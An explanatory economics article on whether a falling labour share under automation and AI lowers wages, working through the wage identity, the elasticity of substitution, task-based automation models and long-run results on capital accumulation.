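# Does a falling labour share mean falling wages? Income shares and pay under automation

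## The labour share and average pay: definitions and arithmetic

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest, including profits, is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land. Economists long treated the split as close to constant, but in the late twentieth century the labour share began to fall in the United States and many other rich countries. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8% of American business output, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Many people fear that automation, particularly artificial intelligence, will reduce the labour share further and lower wages too.

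The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour of work, so average pay can rise even as the labour share falls. Pay falls only if the share shrinks proportionally faster than output per hour grows. Whether that happens depends largely on why the share is falling, because some causes raise output substantially and others do not raise it at all.

### What the terms measure

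National income is the total that people and firms earn from production over a period, in wages, benefits, profits, rent and interest. It is close to the value of total output, since what buyers spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. To get the labour share, statisticians divide workers' compensation, including benefits, by the value of output in the same period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* explains the choices behind the official American figure. The labour income of the self-employed is hard to measure because their earnings mix pay for work with a return on their own capital, so the Bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Output can be gross, or net of the wear on machines and buildings. Net output is better for measuring how much workers get of what the economy can consume, and gross output is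 better for checking whether pay keeps up with productivity.

These choices explain why published figures differ. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) put employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole economy but leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau's 52.8% includes them but excludes farms, general government and non-profit institutions, so only changes within one series are very informative.

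Output per hour, also called labour productivity, is total output divided by hours worked. It can rise without any change in workers' effort or skill, as when a warehouse installs robots and cuts half its staff. The real wage is hourly pay, including benefits, adjusted for prices.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work. Suppose another hour of a baker's time adds $30 of bread, after the cost of flour. If the going wage is $25, the bakery and its rivals all gain by hiring for another hour, and their bidding pushes the wage up towards $30. In a fully competitive market, the bidding stops when the wage equals the marginal product. Real employers have some power over pay, but the economist Philip Trammell, in an essay on wages under full automation, argues that this changes nothing essential so long as the wage stays within some fraction of the marginal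 product.

Output per hour is an average over all the hours worked, while the marginal product of labour is the output added by the last hour. Under competition, the labour share equals the marginal product divided by output per hour. If the last hour adds $48 and the average hour yields $80, labour gets 60%. The share therefore falls whenever output per hour grows faster than the marginal product, even if both are growing.

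Most models of automation also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and capital, with the same technology, doubles output. Scarce land and minerals could make output less than double, and greater specialisation could make it more than double, but Trammell judges both effects weak near present conditions. Under constant returns, output per hour of work depends on technology and on the amount of capital per hour of work, not on the size of the economy. If markets are also competitive, total wages and returns to capital add up to the whole of output.

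### The wage identity

Write *Y* for total output, *L* for total hours worked and *w* for the average hourly wage. Total pay is then *wL*, and the labour share, written λ, is

λ = *wL* / *Y*.

Multiplying both sides by *Y*/*L* gives

*w* = λ × (*Y*/*L*),

or in words, wage = labour share × output per hour. With a share of 60% and output of $80 an hour, the average wage is $48. If the share drops to 50% while output rises to $100 an hour, the wage is $50. The labour economist David Autor and B.N. Kausik start from this equation in their proof that automation can cut the share and raise pay (Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, assume competition and constant returns for the proof). The equation itself needs neither assumption. It is bookkeeping, and it holds under monopoly, central planning or anything else.

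For small changes, a product grows at the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

growth of the wage = growth of the labour share + growth of output per hour.

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein rearranges the same relation to show that the change in the share equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. The share falls when productivity grows faster than real average pay, which can happen without real pay falling.

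Bernstein's version is exact only if "inflation" means the prices of what businesses produce. Official real wages use the prices of what households buy, and the two differ because households buy imports and do not buy industrial machinery. When consumer prices rise faster, real pay lags behind output per hour even at a constant labour share. Between 1990 and 2000, American output per hour outgrew real hourly pay by about 0.7 percentage points a year, although the labour share rose slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* attributes that whole gap to the price difference. From 2000 to 2015 the gap was 1.1 points a year, of which the falling share contributed 0.6. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2% and real hourly pay fell 0.1%, leaving a gap of 2.3 points due to the share and the price difference combined.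 A chart of pay trailing productivity therefore does not prove that the labour share has fallen by the same amount. The examples that follow assume that both sets of prices move together.

### The break-even rule

Between two dates, the ratio of the later average wage to the earlier one equals the same ratio for the labour share multiplied by the same ratio for output per hour. The average wage stays the same if output per hour has grown by a factor equal to the old share divided by the new one, and falls if output per hour has grown by less.

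Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 40% over 20 years. The effect on wages depends on the proportional fall, which is one third, rather than the fall of 20 percentage points. Spread over 20 years, it lowers annual wage growth by about 2.0 percentage points. To make up for it, output per hour must rise by half (60 divided by 40 is 1.5), or just over 2.0% a year.

That happens to be very near what the American economy has managed. Productivity in the nonfarm business sector has grown at 2.1% a year since 1947, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, though at only 1.5% between late 2007 and late 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the long-run rate again for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Small differences around these rates decide whether pay rises or falls:

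| Growth of output per hour, per year | Average wage after 20 years, share steady at 60% | Average wage after 20 years, share falling to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | up 35% | down 10% |
| 2.1% | up 52% | up 1% |
| 3.0% | up 81% | up 20% |

At the historical rate, then, a fall of this size would leave workers with almost exactly the real wage they began with, even though output per hour had grown by half over two decades. Their pay would not have been cut, but they would have missed a raise of about 50%, and it is reasonable to call that a loss.

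Some economists expect a far larger fall. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) examines a claim by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that AI will take labour's share of income to zero. Suppose the share falls from 60% to 6%. Output per hour would then have to rise tenfold to keep the average wage unchanged. At 2.1% a year, that would take about 110 years. Doing it in 20 years would require growth of 12% a year, far above the long-run American rate.

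The lower the labour share, the more output per hour must grow to keep wages level when the share falls further. A fall from 60% to 54% requires 11% more output per hour, while a fall from 12% to 6%, also six points, requires twice as much output per hour.

The labour share can fall towards zero while wages rise for ever. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) set out conditions under which automation drives labour's share to zero in the long run, and find that real wages could still rise indefinitely, with machines displacing people gradually. For example, if output per hour grows at 3% a year and the wage at 1%, the labour share halves about every 35 years while the wage doubles about every 70. The wage would be zero only if the share were exactly zero, which never happens in this example, however long those growth rates continue.

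### What the arithmetic leaves out

The identity does not show why the labour share fell, because different causes can produce the same fall. Suppose the share falls from 60% to 57% in two countries. In one, firms install machines that raise output per hour by 10%, and the average wage rises by 4.5%. In the other, firms gain the power to charge higher prices while output per hour stays the same, and the average wage falls by 5%.

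The example also shows that the two terms are linked, since the machines in the first country lowered the share and raised output per hour at the same time. Autor and Kausik distinguish a direct effect, the loss to workers from a smaller share of given output, from an indirect effect, the change in output that comes with the smaller share. If a 1% fall in the share brings more than a 1% rise in output per hour, the average wage goes up. They apply this reasoning only to falls caused by innovation or capital accumulation. When market power causes the fall, they expect wages to drop with nothing to offset the loss.

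The 60%-to-40% example can't be treated as a forecast, because the table holds productivity growth fixed while the labour share falls, as if the technology that shifted a third of labour's income to capital had no effect on output. The effect might be small. Autor and Kausik cite the worry about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers over a wide range of tasks for a minimal gain in productivity. But the size of the effect has to be established from evidence about the technology and can't be derived from the identity. The same is true of full automation. Trammell observes that almost any economic model implies it would greatly raise output and greatly cut the labour share, so wages, which are the product of the two, could rise or fall.

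### Pay per hour and labour income per adult

Labour income per adult is the hourly wage multiplied by the average hours worked per adult, counting adults who do not work. A higher hourly wage does not raise the labour income of someone who has no work. Labour income per adult also equals the labour share multiplied by output per adult, so it can rise while the labour share falls if output per adult grows enough.

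If automation lets a country produce the same total output with half the hours of work, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, the average hourly wage rises by 50% because output per hour has doubled. But labour income per adult falls by a quarter, since output per adult is unchanged. If everyone now works half as many hours, many may consider this a decent trade. If half the workforce has lost its jobs instead, only those who kept their jobs get the 50% rise.

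Average pay can also rise when nobody gets a raise. If ten people work equal hours, five at $40 an hour and five at $15, their average wage is $27.50. If three of the low-paid workers then lose their jobs and the other seven stay on the same pay, the average rises by about 19%, to nearly $33.

Something like this happened in the United States in 2020. In the second quarter, during the lockdowns, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 10.6% and labour cost per unit of output at 8.5%, according to the revised figures in investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020). Together these imply that average hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of about 20% while employment collapsed. In the third quarter, as furloughed low-wage workers returned, hours rose at an annual rate of 37.1% and average compensation per hour fell at a rate of 2.3%, according to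 investingLive's *US nonfarm productivity for 3Q (F) +4.6% vs. +4.9% estimate* (2020). The financial news site attributed the turn in labour costs to the changing mix of workers, and thought it impossible to separate signal from noise in the series. An automation wave that removed mainly low-paid jobs would also raise the average, and for longer, while one that removed well-paid office work would lower it even if every remaining worker's pay held steady.

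The labour share also doesn't show how pay is divided among workers, because a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income. Average pay may therefore rise without any increase for the median worker.

The effect of a falling labour share on pay depends on why the share is falling, how much output grows meanwhile, and how pay is distributed among workers. Cheaper capital, machines that take over tasks, and employers with more market power can all lower the share, but they have quite different effects on wages. Distribution matters because the mean wage can rise while a great many people earn less or nothing.

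## When capital accumulates: the elasticity of substitution

In the simplest case, workers get more machines, or better machines of the same kind, while the method of production stays the same. For example, a farm buys a second tractor, or a hospital replaces a scanner with a faster one. In the standard model with two inputs, capital and labour, this can lower the labour share but can't lower the average wage. How much the wage rises, and whether the labour share rises or falls, both depend on how easily employers can replace workers with machines.

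### The elasticity of substitution and the CES function

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily employers replace labour with capital. It is the percentage change in capital per hour of work when the wage rises by 1% relative to the cost of using capital. In the survey *σ*, Chirinko (2008) traces the idea to the economists John Hicks and Joan Robinson, who arrived at it separately in the 1930s.

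Suppose a fruit farm spends $600,000 a year on wages and $400,000 on machinery, and hourly wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machinery. If σ is 0.5, the farm uses about 5% more machinery per hour of work, which is too little to offset the rise in pay, so wages go from 60% of its costs to about 61%. If σ is 2, the farm uses about 20% more machinery per hour of work, and wages fall to about 58% of its costs.

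Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the shares do not change. When σ is zero, production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry, so an extra lorry without a driver adds nothing. When σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and a machine can always do the work of some fixed number of people.

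A production function is a formula for the output that given amounts of capital and labour yield. Most work on this question uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which σ is the same however much capital there is. Robert Solow introduced it in 1956, and a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Solow and two colleagues made it popular. With *K* for capital and *L* for hours of work, it is

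*Y* = [*a* *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. Better machines count as more machines in the formula, so if each one does 10% more work, *K* is 10% larger.

### What 1% more capital does

Three results follow from competition and constant returns to scale, whether or not the production function is CES. In these results, *s* is the capital share, *r* is the cost of using one unit of capital for a year, and hours of work are fixed.

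Under competition, *r* equals the marginal product of capital, so 1 per cent more capital raises output by 1 per cent of capital's income. That income is a fraction *s* of output, so output rises by *s* per cent.

The owners of the new machines receive all of that extra output, because each new machine earns what it adds. Any gain to workers therefore has to come from the owners of the existing machines, whose return falls as machines become more plentiful. By the definition of σ, when capital per hour rises by 1%, the wage rises by 1/σ per cent relative to *r*. Together, these two conditions imply that the wage rises by *s*/σ per cent and *r* falls by (1 − *s*)/σ per cent.

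The labour share changes by the growth of the wage minus the growth of output per hour. For 1% more capital, then:

- output per hour rises by *s* per cent;
- the average wage rises by *s*/σ per cent;
- the labour share changes by *s*(1 − σ)/σ per cent.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo derive the same expressions for an improvement in the quality of machines (Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*). With a capital share of 0.4, 10% more capital has roughly these effects:

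| σ | Output per hour | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 4% | up 8% | up 4% |
| 1 | up 4% | up 4% | no change |
| 1.25 | up 4% | up 3.2% | down 0.8% |
| 4 | up 4% | up 1% | down 3% |
| infinite | up 4% | no change | down 4% |

At σ = 1.25, the labour share falls from 60% to about 59.5%. The wage rises by 3.2%, less than the 4% growth in output per hour. The wage rises at every finite σ because an hour of work adds more output when there is more capital to work with. It stays flat only under perfect substitution, which becomes important if machines can do all work.

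Accumulation therefore always passes the break-even test for wages, even over long periods. In the CES function, the wage is proportional to output per hour raised to the power 1/σ. If σ is 1.25 and accumulation alone doubles output per hour, the wage rises by 74% while the labour share falls from 60% to 52%. That doubling would require almost five times as much capital per hour of work. With σ at 0.5 and the same starting shares, accumulation could raise output per hour by at most about 67%, because labour would become the bottleneck.

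### When more productive workers earn less

Technology can also augment labour, so that each hour of work does what 1.01 hours did before. In this model, this is riskier for wages than better machines are.

The hourly wage is the number of effective hours in an hour of work multiplied by the price of one effective hour. A 1% improvement raises the number of effective hours by 1%. It also makes effective labour more plentiful relative to capital, which lowers the price of an effective hour by *s*/σ per cent. The wage therefore changes by 1 − *s*/σ per cent, so it falls if σ is below the capital share, *s*.

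Suppose the capital share is 0.4 and σ is 0.3, and packers at a depot learn to load lorries 10% faster, but the depot gets no more lorries. Output rises by about 6% and the wage falls by about 3.3%. The wage falls because there is more effective labour for the same amount of equipment, and labour can't easily replace equipment. The loss lasts only until capital catches up. If the stock of equipment also grows by 10%, the wage ends up 10% higher than at the start.

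Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the falling-wage case unrealistic because they put σ between 0.5 and 1 and the capital share between 0.3 and 0.4. With those values, labour-augmenting technology raises pay, although it lowers the labour share whenever σ is below 1.

### The dispute over σ

Whether capital accumulation could have caused the fall in the labour share depends on σ, which is hard to measure. If firms buy machines after wages rise, they may be responding to the higher wages, or the machines may have improved. In 1978, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and a colleague proved that data on output, inputs and their prices over time are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Economists also need changes in wages or capital costs that are unrelated to changes in technology, or an assumption about how technology developed.

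The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. Using data on 59 countries from 1975 to 2012, they found that labour's share of corporate output had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide. Over the same period, the price of investment goods such as computers and machinery fell by about 25% relative to consumer goods. They argued that cheaper equipment had led firms to use so much more of it that capital's share rose.

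To test this, they compared countries. The labour share had tended to fall most where the price of investment goods had fallen most, and the strength of that relation implied a σ of about 1.25. Because the method uses only differences between countries, the worldwide fall in the labour share could not itself push the estimate above 1. With σ at 1.25, cheaper investment goods account for 2.6 points of the five-point fall in the labour share.

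However, the relation was no longer statistically significant when Karabarbounis and Neiman used the labour share of the whole economy instead of the corporate sector. They have a reasonable defence for preferring corporate accounts, which avoid the guesswork about the self-employed. A more serious objection is that they assumed the yearly cost of using a machine had followed its purchase price. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, point out that the yearly cost also depends on interest rates, which in their model stay high while consumption is still growing towards its new level. The cost of using capital then keeps falling after machine prices have levelled off. An economist who looks only at the prices will attribute a large drop in the labour share to a small drop in prices, and so overestimate σ.

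Glover and Short added consumption growth to the calculation and got an average σ of 0.97, which they could not distinguish statistically from 1. If σ was 0.97, cheaper equipment would have raised the labour share very slightly.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in high-wage and low-wage areas. Wages differ between places partly for reasons unrelated to manufacturing technology, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. The comparison put σ within a single plant at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Substitution across manufacturing as a whole is greater, because when wages rise, plants that rely more on machines can undercut the others and take their customers. This shift in customers accounts for about a third of all substitution and brings σ for the sector to between 0.5 and 0.7. More plentiful capital therefore can't explain why labour's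 share of American manufacturing income fell by more than 15 points. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to technology that favoured capital.

Their figures cover one sector of one rich country. In the 2014 version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval found substantially higher values of σ in less-developed countries. The International Monetary Fund found the opposite pattern in 2017, with σ above 1 in developed economies and below 1 in emerging ones.

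Surveys of the literature mostly favour values of σ below 1. Chirinko judged in 2008 that the evidence pointed to a value between 0.40 and 0.60. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87. Autor and Kausik's fit gives 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined. Some economists favour values above 1, including Thomas Piketty, who blames the falling labour share on the accumulation of capital and puts σ between 1.3 and 1.6.

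*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey, covering 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. The less precise estimates tended to be higher, whereas in an unbiased literature they would scatter evenly around the true value. This suggests that researchers and journals favoured large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods that Gechert and colleagues consider best, including comparisons between industries rather than countries, lowered it to 0.3.

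If 0.3 is right, σ is below the capital share, and the depot case has to be taken seriously. But the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.6, and Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best methods is partly a matter of judgment.

Estimates of σ can also be biased downward. Firms can take years to replace equipment after wages change, so year-to-year data understate how much they eventually substitute. Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, found that methods that don't filter out temporary fluctuations underestimate σ by 40% to 70%. Chirinko's earlier survey discussed this problem at length and still put σ at 0.40 to 0.60.

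On balance, σ has probably been below 1, which would mean that capital accumulation raised the labour share and something else lowered it. The dispute matters less for wages, because no estimate in it implies that accumulation cuts pay. If capital grows by 10% and the capital share is 0.4, wages rise by 8% when σ is 0.5 and by 3.2% when it is 1.25.

### AI as a separate kind of capital

That reassurance depends on there being only two inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) divides capital into AI capital and physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines. AI capital and labour form a CES bundle, which combines with physical capital to make output. In this model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital only.

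Yango then adds AI capital while holding physical capital and hours of work fixed, and finds that the labour share falls for any σ above 1, but the wage falls only if σ exceeds 1 divided by the share of physical capital. With that share at 0.33, the wage threshold is about 3.03.

In the main example, σ is 2 and AI earns about a fifth of the labour–AI bundle's income. Adding 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and cuts the labour share by 1.03%. If σ were 5 and the income shares were the same, Yango's formulas imply that the wage would fall by about 0.3%, although output would still rise by 1.38%.

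AI can lower wages because it competes with labour for the same physical capital. If AI is a close substitute for people, adding it is like bringing more workers into a factory that has not grown. Everyone has less equipment, so the last hour of work adds less output. But if investors respond by adding physical capital until its return falls back to its old level, the wage ends up higher than it started for any finite σ.

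Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible, since even the high estimates for capital and labour reach only about 1.3. Those estimates are weak evidence about AI because they come from decades when firms used tractors, machine tools and computers, most of which needed an operator. Software that can do a whole job unaided may be a much closer substitute for a worker than those machines were. Yango concedes that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

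### When the function itself changes

The analysis so far has kept the production function fixed and changed only the amount or quality of the inputs. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this misses what is distinctive about automation, which is that machines begin to do tasks that previously only people could do. In a bakery, a faster oven is better capital, but a machine that shapes loaves bakers used to shape by hand changes the production function.

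In the CES formula, this kind of change raises capital's weight and lowers labour's. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that no combination of better machines and better workers is equivalent to it. The labour share falls whatever the value of σ, even if it is 0.5. The average wage can fall too, even with only two inputs.

Automation of this kind also raises the return on capital and so encourages investment. Capital may then accumulate while the labour share falls, even if σ is below 1 and the extra capital is limiting the fall. The two trends together therefore do not establish that accumulation caused the fall or that σ is above 1.

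## When machines take over tasks

Economists analyse this kind of automation by dividing production into tasks. A bakery's work, for example, includes mixing, shaping, baking, delivering and serving customers, and machines may be able to do only some of these. When machines take over a task, the average wage can rise or fall, depending on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker and on whether investors then build more machines.

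### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, set out the best-known version. They order the tasks that go into output by how good people are at them compared with machines. Machines can do the tasks up to some point in that order, and only people can do the rest. Where a firm could use either, it uses whichever is cheaper. New automation technology moves the point so that machines can do more of the tasks.

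The displacement effect is the loss of demand for labour in the tasks that machines take over. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, where each extra hour adds less output, and this pushes wages down. The productivity effect pushes wages up. A bakery that shapes its loaves more cheaply by machine can cut its prices and sell more bread, so it needs more delivery drivers. Its customers also spend the money they save on haircuts, restaurant meals and other things that take labour to produce.

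People also take up new tasks, as radiologists and programmers did in the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and it raises both the labour share and the wage. In their model, automation and new tasks can stay in balance, with a stable labour share, because automation makes labour cheaper to use. That makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms eventually automate everything.

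### How cheap must the machine be?

Suppose every task takes the same fixed share of spending, whatever it costs to do. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, their owners get a fraction β of income and workers get 1 − β. Each additional 1% of all tasks that machines take over therefore lowers the labour share by one percentage point, however productive the machines are.

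Let *w* be the hourly wage and *R* the cost of renting a machine that does the same work as an hour of labour, including interest and wear. Count capital, *K*, in units that each replace one hour of work. If firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and *L* hours of labour evenly over the others, output is

*Y* = (*K*/β)^β × (*L*/(1 − β))^(1 − β).

When a machine takes over a task, firms can do *w*/*R* times as much of it for the same money. A small increase in β therefore raises output proportionally by ln(*w*/*R*) times that increase, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) derives the same expression for the productivity gain from automation. If the machine costs half as much as the worker, *w*/*R* is 2 and ln 2 is about 0.69, so automating 1% of tasks raises output by about 0.7% without any additional capital.

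The proportional fall in the labour share has to come off this gain, so with capital and hours fixed, the wage changes by

ln(*w*/*R*) − 1/(1 − β)

per unit of β. The logarithm measures the productivity effect, and 1/(1 − β) measures the displacement effect. Automating slightly more raises the wage only if ln(*w*/*R*) exceeds 1/(1 − β).

This condition is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as automation proceeds. At a labour share of 60%, 1/(1 − β) is 1.67, and the wage must be more than 5.3 times the cost of the machine, so the machine must cost less than about a fifth as much as the worker. By the time the labour share is 30%, the machine must cost less than 4% as much.

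But the amount of capital doesn't stay fixed. When machines take over more tasks, demand for the existing stock rises, and its owners can charge more for it. That gives investors a reason to build more machines. Suppose they keep building until *R* returns to its original level.

The gain in output from given amounts of capital and labour has to go to somebody. As Moll and colleagues show, it equals the labour share times the growth of the wage, plus the capital share times the growth of *R*. If *R* ends up unchanged, all of the gain goes to workers, and the wage changes by

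ln(*w*/*R*) / (1 − β)

per unit of β. This is positive whenever the machine is cheaper than the worker, which it must be or firms would not install it. Any cost-saving automation therefore raises the average wage once capital has adjusted.

The table shows what happens when machines take over 1% of all tasks. In every row, the labour share falls from 60% to 59%.

| Cost of the machine relative to the worker | Average wage, capital fixed | Average wage, capital adjusted |
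|---|---|---|
| 90% | down 1.6% | up 0.2% |
| 50% | down 1.0% | up 1.2% |
| 19% | no change | up 2.9% |
| 10% | up 0.6% | up 4.0% |

If the machine costs half as much as the worker, output rises by 0.7% with capital fixed, but the labour share falls by 1.7% of its initial value, so the wage falls by about 1.0%. The cost of renting a machine rises by about 3%. Investors then add about 5.5% to the capital stock, which brings the rental cost back down and raises output to 2.9%, and the wage to about 1.2%, above their starting levels.

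The machine in the top row is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. An automated phone line that costs 90% as much as the receptionist displaces just as much labour as one that costs 10% as much, but the firm saves very little and so hardly expands. In this model, mediocre machines are therefore worse for workers than excellent ones. Even so-so automation raises the wage by 0.2% in the long run, but that is small compensation for people who have spent years on lower pay in the meantime.

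If machines at half the worker's cost kept taking over tasks until the labour share had halved, from 60% to 30%, and *R* never changed, the average wage would double. Output per hour would have to quadruple, and the economy would need seven times as much capital. Accumulating that much capital takes a long time, and slow accumulation may be one reason British wages stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation. The model shows whether automation raises or lowers wages only if the cost saving and the response of investment are known, so how much robots and AI have actually changed wages has to be measured.

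### Why labour gets the gains in the long run

The long-run result does not depend on the Cobb-Douglas formula. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who proved it in 1965 for an economy with a single good.

Suppose $100 of output takes three hours of work and $40 in capital costs. Competition leaves no profit beyond the normal return on capital, so workers earn the other $60, or $20 an hour. Then a new method cuts the work to two hours but raises capital costs to $50. At the old wage this method costs $90, so firms that adopt it make an extra $10 on every $100 of output. They expand and bid for workers until the wage reaches $25 and the extra profit is gone. The wage has risen by 25% even though the labour share has fallen from 60% to 50%.

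Owners of capital can't keep the $10 as long as others will supply more capital at the old price. But Simon also saw that the wage can fall if the new method uses so much capital that interest rates rise sharply. In this example, a 20% rise in the cost of capital would wipe out the gain, and a 30% rise would cut the wage to $17.50.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, extend the proof to an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker. They allow technology to change in any way that lowers costs, and they compare the long-run positions of economies that differ only in how advanced their technology is. They reach three results:

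- The average real wage rises if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- At least one kind of worker gains, even if investment goods do become more expensive.
- Every kind of worker gains if people can move freely between occupations, because the pay gaps between occupations then stay constant.

Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, explains intuitively why the average wage rises. Better technology produces more output, so somebody must gain. New capital earns only what it adds to output, and existing capital gains only if capital goods become more expensive. The rest of the gain goes to labour, the one input whose supply doesn't expand in the long run.

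Over several decades, people may be able to move between occupations almost freely. Manning compared American occupations between 1980 and 2012 and found that where employment grew by an extra 10%, wages grew by only about 0.5% more. If people could not easily move into growing occupations, employers there would probably have had to raise pay much more. Manning calls this evidence suggestive rather than definitive, and it is little guide to how a 55-year-old would fare if their trade disappeared.

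### What can break the result

Caselli and Manning assume constant returns to scale. This assumption would fail if robots needed a rare mineral, whose owners could then take the gains that would otherwise have gone to labour. They also assume perfect competition. The result still holds if markups stay constant, but if technology lets firms raise them, higher profits can absorb the gain.

Another assumption is that people divide their spending among goods in the same way whatever their income, so a single price index applies to all workers. But workers gain less if they rarely buy the goods that become cheaper.

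The condition on investment goods matters too. Caselli and Manning describe an economy where one group of workers makes consumer goods, another makes machines, and nobody can switch. A new technology makes machines much more useful for producing consumer goods but not for producing more machines. The price of machines rises relative to consumer goods, their owners get richer, and the average wage can fall, although the workers who build the machines gain. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that this relative price has historically fallen.

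Economists disagree mostly about the cost of capital. Caselli and Manning hold the interest rate constant. In standard growth models this is a reasonable long-run assumption, because the return on saving depends on how patient people are and how fast the economy grows. If automation pushes the return above that level, people save more until it comes back down. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason for technology to change people's patience.

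In Moll and colleagues' model, households occasionally lose their wealth, for example because a business fails or an heir squanders the inheritance, and someone has to rebuild it from wages. When automation makes capital more important in production, households must accumulate more of it relative to their wages. Even if their patience hasn't changed, they do so only for a higher return, so part of the gain from automation goes permanently to owners of wealth.

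In one simulation, a wave of automation raises the capital share from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014. Machines do the newly automated tasks for 30% less than workers did, which raises overall productivity by 2.5%. The return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. The average wage is 3% lower in 2020 than it would have been without the automation, and it is still 1% lower in the long run. If the cost of capital had not changed, the same productivity gain would have raised the average wage by roughly 4%.

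Yet the supply of capital in this simulation responds strongly to the return, with each additional tenth of a percentage point drawing in about 5% more capital. The small rise in the return matters because owners earn it on the whole capital stock, including machines unrelated to the new technology, whereas the saving comes only from the newly automated tasks. A larger saving per task would have left more for workers, so the problem is again partly one of so-so automation.

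Interest on safe government bonds has fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. This supports their mechanism, although other changes, such as higher markups, could also have raised returns.

In the model, the yearly cost of using a machine starts at 11.5% of its price, so even a rise of 2 points would increase that cost by only about 17%. The roughly 25% fall in the relative price of investment goods would more than offset this. Capital therefore probably became cheaper to use over this period, and technology as a whole probably raised the average wage. Automation alone may still have lowered it, since cheaper equipment is partly a different kind of progress.

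Manning notes that if returns rise and wages fall, the problem is too little investment. Once firms are using a technology, additional capital lowers *R* and raises the wage, contrary to the common intuition that workers would be better off if firms bought fewer machines.

*Robot Arithmetic* also does not cover the years before capital has adjusted, when the wage may be below its starting point. It assumes that labour is scarce. If robots could do everything that people do, and firms could build as many as they liked, labour would no longer be the scarce input and the argument would no longer apply.

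### A labour share that falls for ever

In the task model, the labour share falls when someone invents a new way to automate. Ray and Mookherjee show that it can also fall without new inventions, because people keep saving. They assume that machines could already do every task, though often at a higher cost than a person's wage. As capital accumulates, wages rise relative to the price of machines, so firms automate one task after another.

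The process depends on a difference between owning machines and having skills. An investor can own a thousand identical machines, but a worker can do only so many hours in one occupation. People can retrain and move to jobs that machines have not yet taken, and in the model they do, but retraining doesn't increase the hours they can work.

The labour share can fall in this way even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and task work is below 1 in every industry, because cheaper capital leads firms to replace people with robots in the tasks themselves. Estimates of the elasticity from past decades can't rule this out.

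The labour share can fall to zero only if robots can produce more robots without human help, a condition Ray and Mookherjee call self-replication. In their main example, making robots takes both machinery and task work, and even with unlimited machinery, one unit of task work yields at most two units of robot services. A robot that does less than half as much task work as a person therefore can't replace itself. In that case, firms never use robots, growth eventually stops, and the labour share stays at 50%. If a robot does more than half as much, and some households are patient enough to keep saving, the economy grows without limit and the labour share falls toward zero.

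Whether wages also grow without limit depends on how much people can contribute, compared with robots, in the jobs that are hardest to automate. Suppose that in every occupation, 100 robots can replace what one additional person contributes. No employer will then pay a worker more than the cost of 100 robots. Self-replication limits the price of robots, so it also limits wages, however rich the economy becomes. But wages can rise forever if no such number exists, meaning that for any number of robots, even a million, there is some occupation in which one additional person contributes more. Everyone shares in the rise if the cost of retraining is limited.

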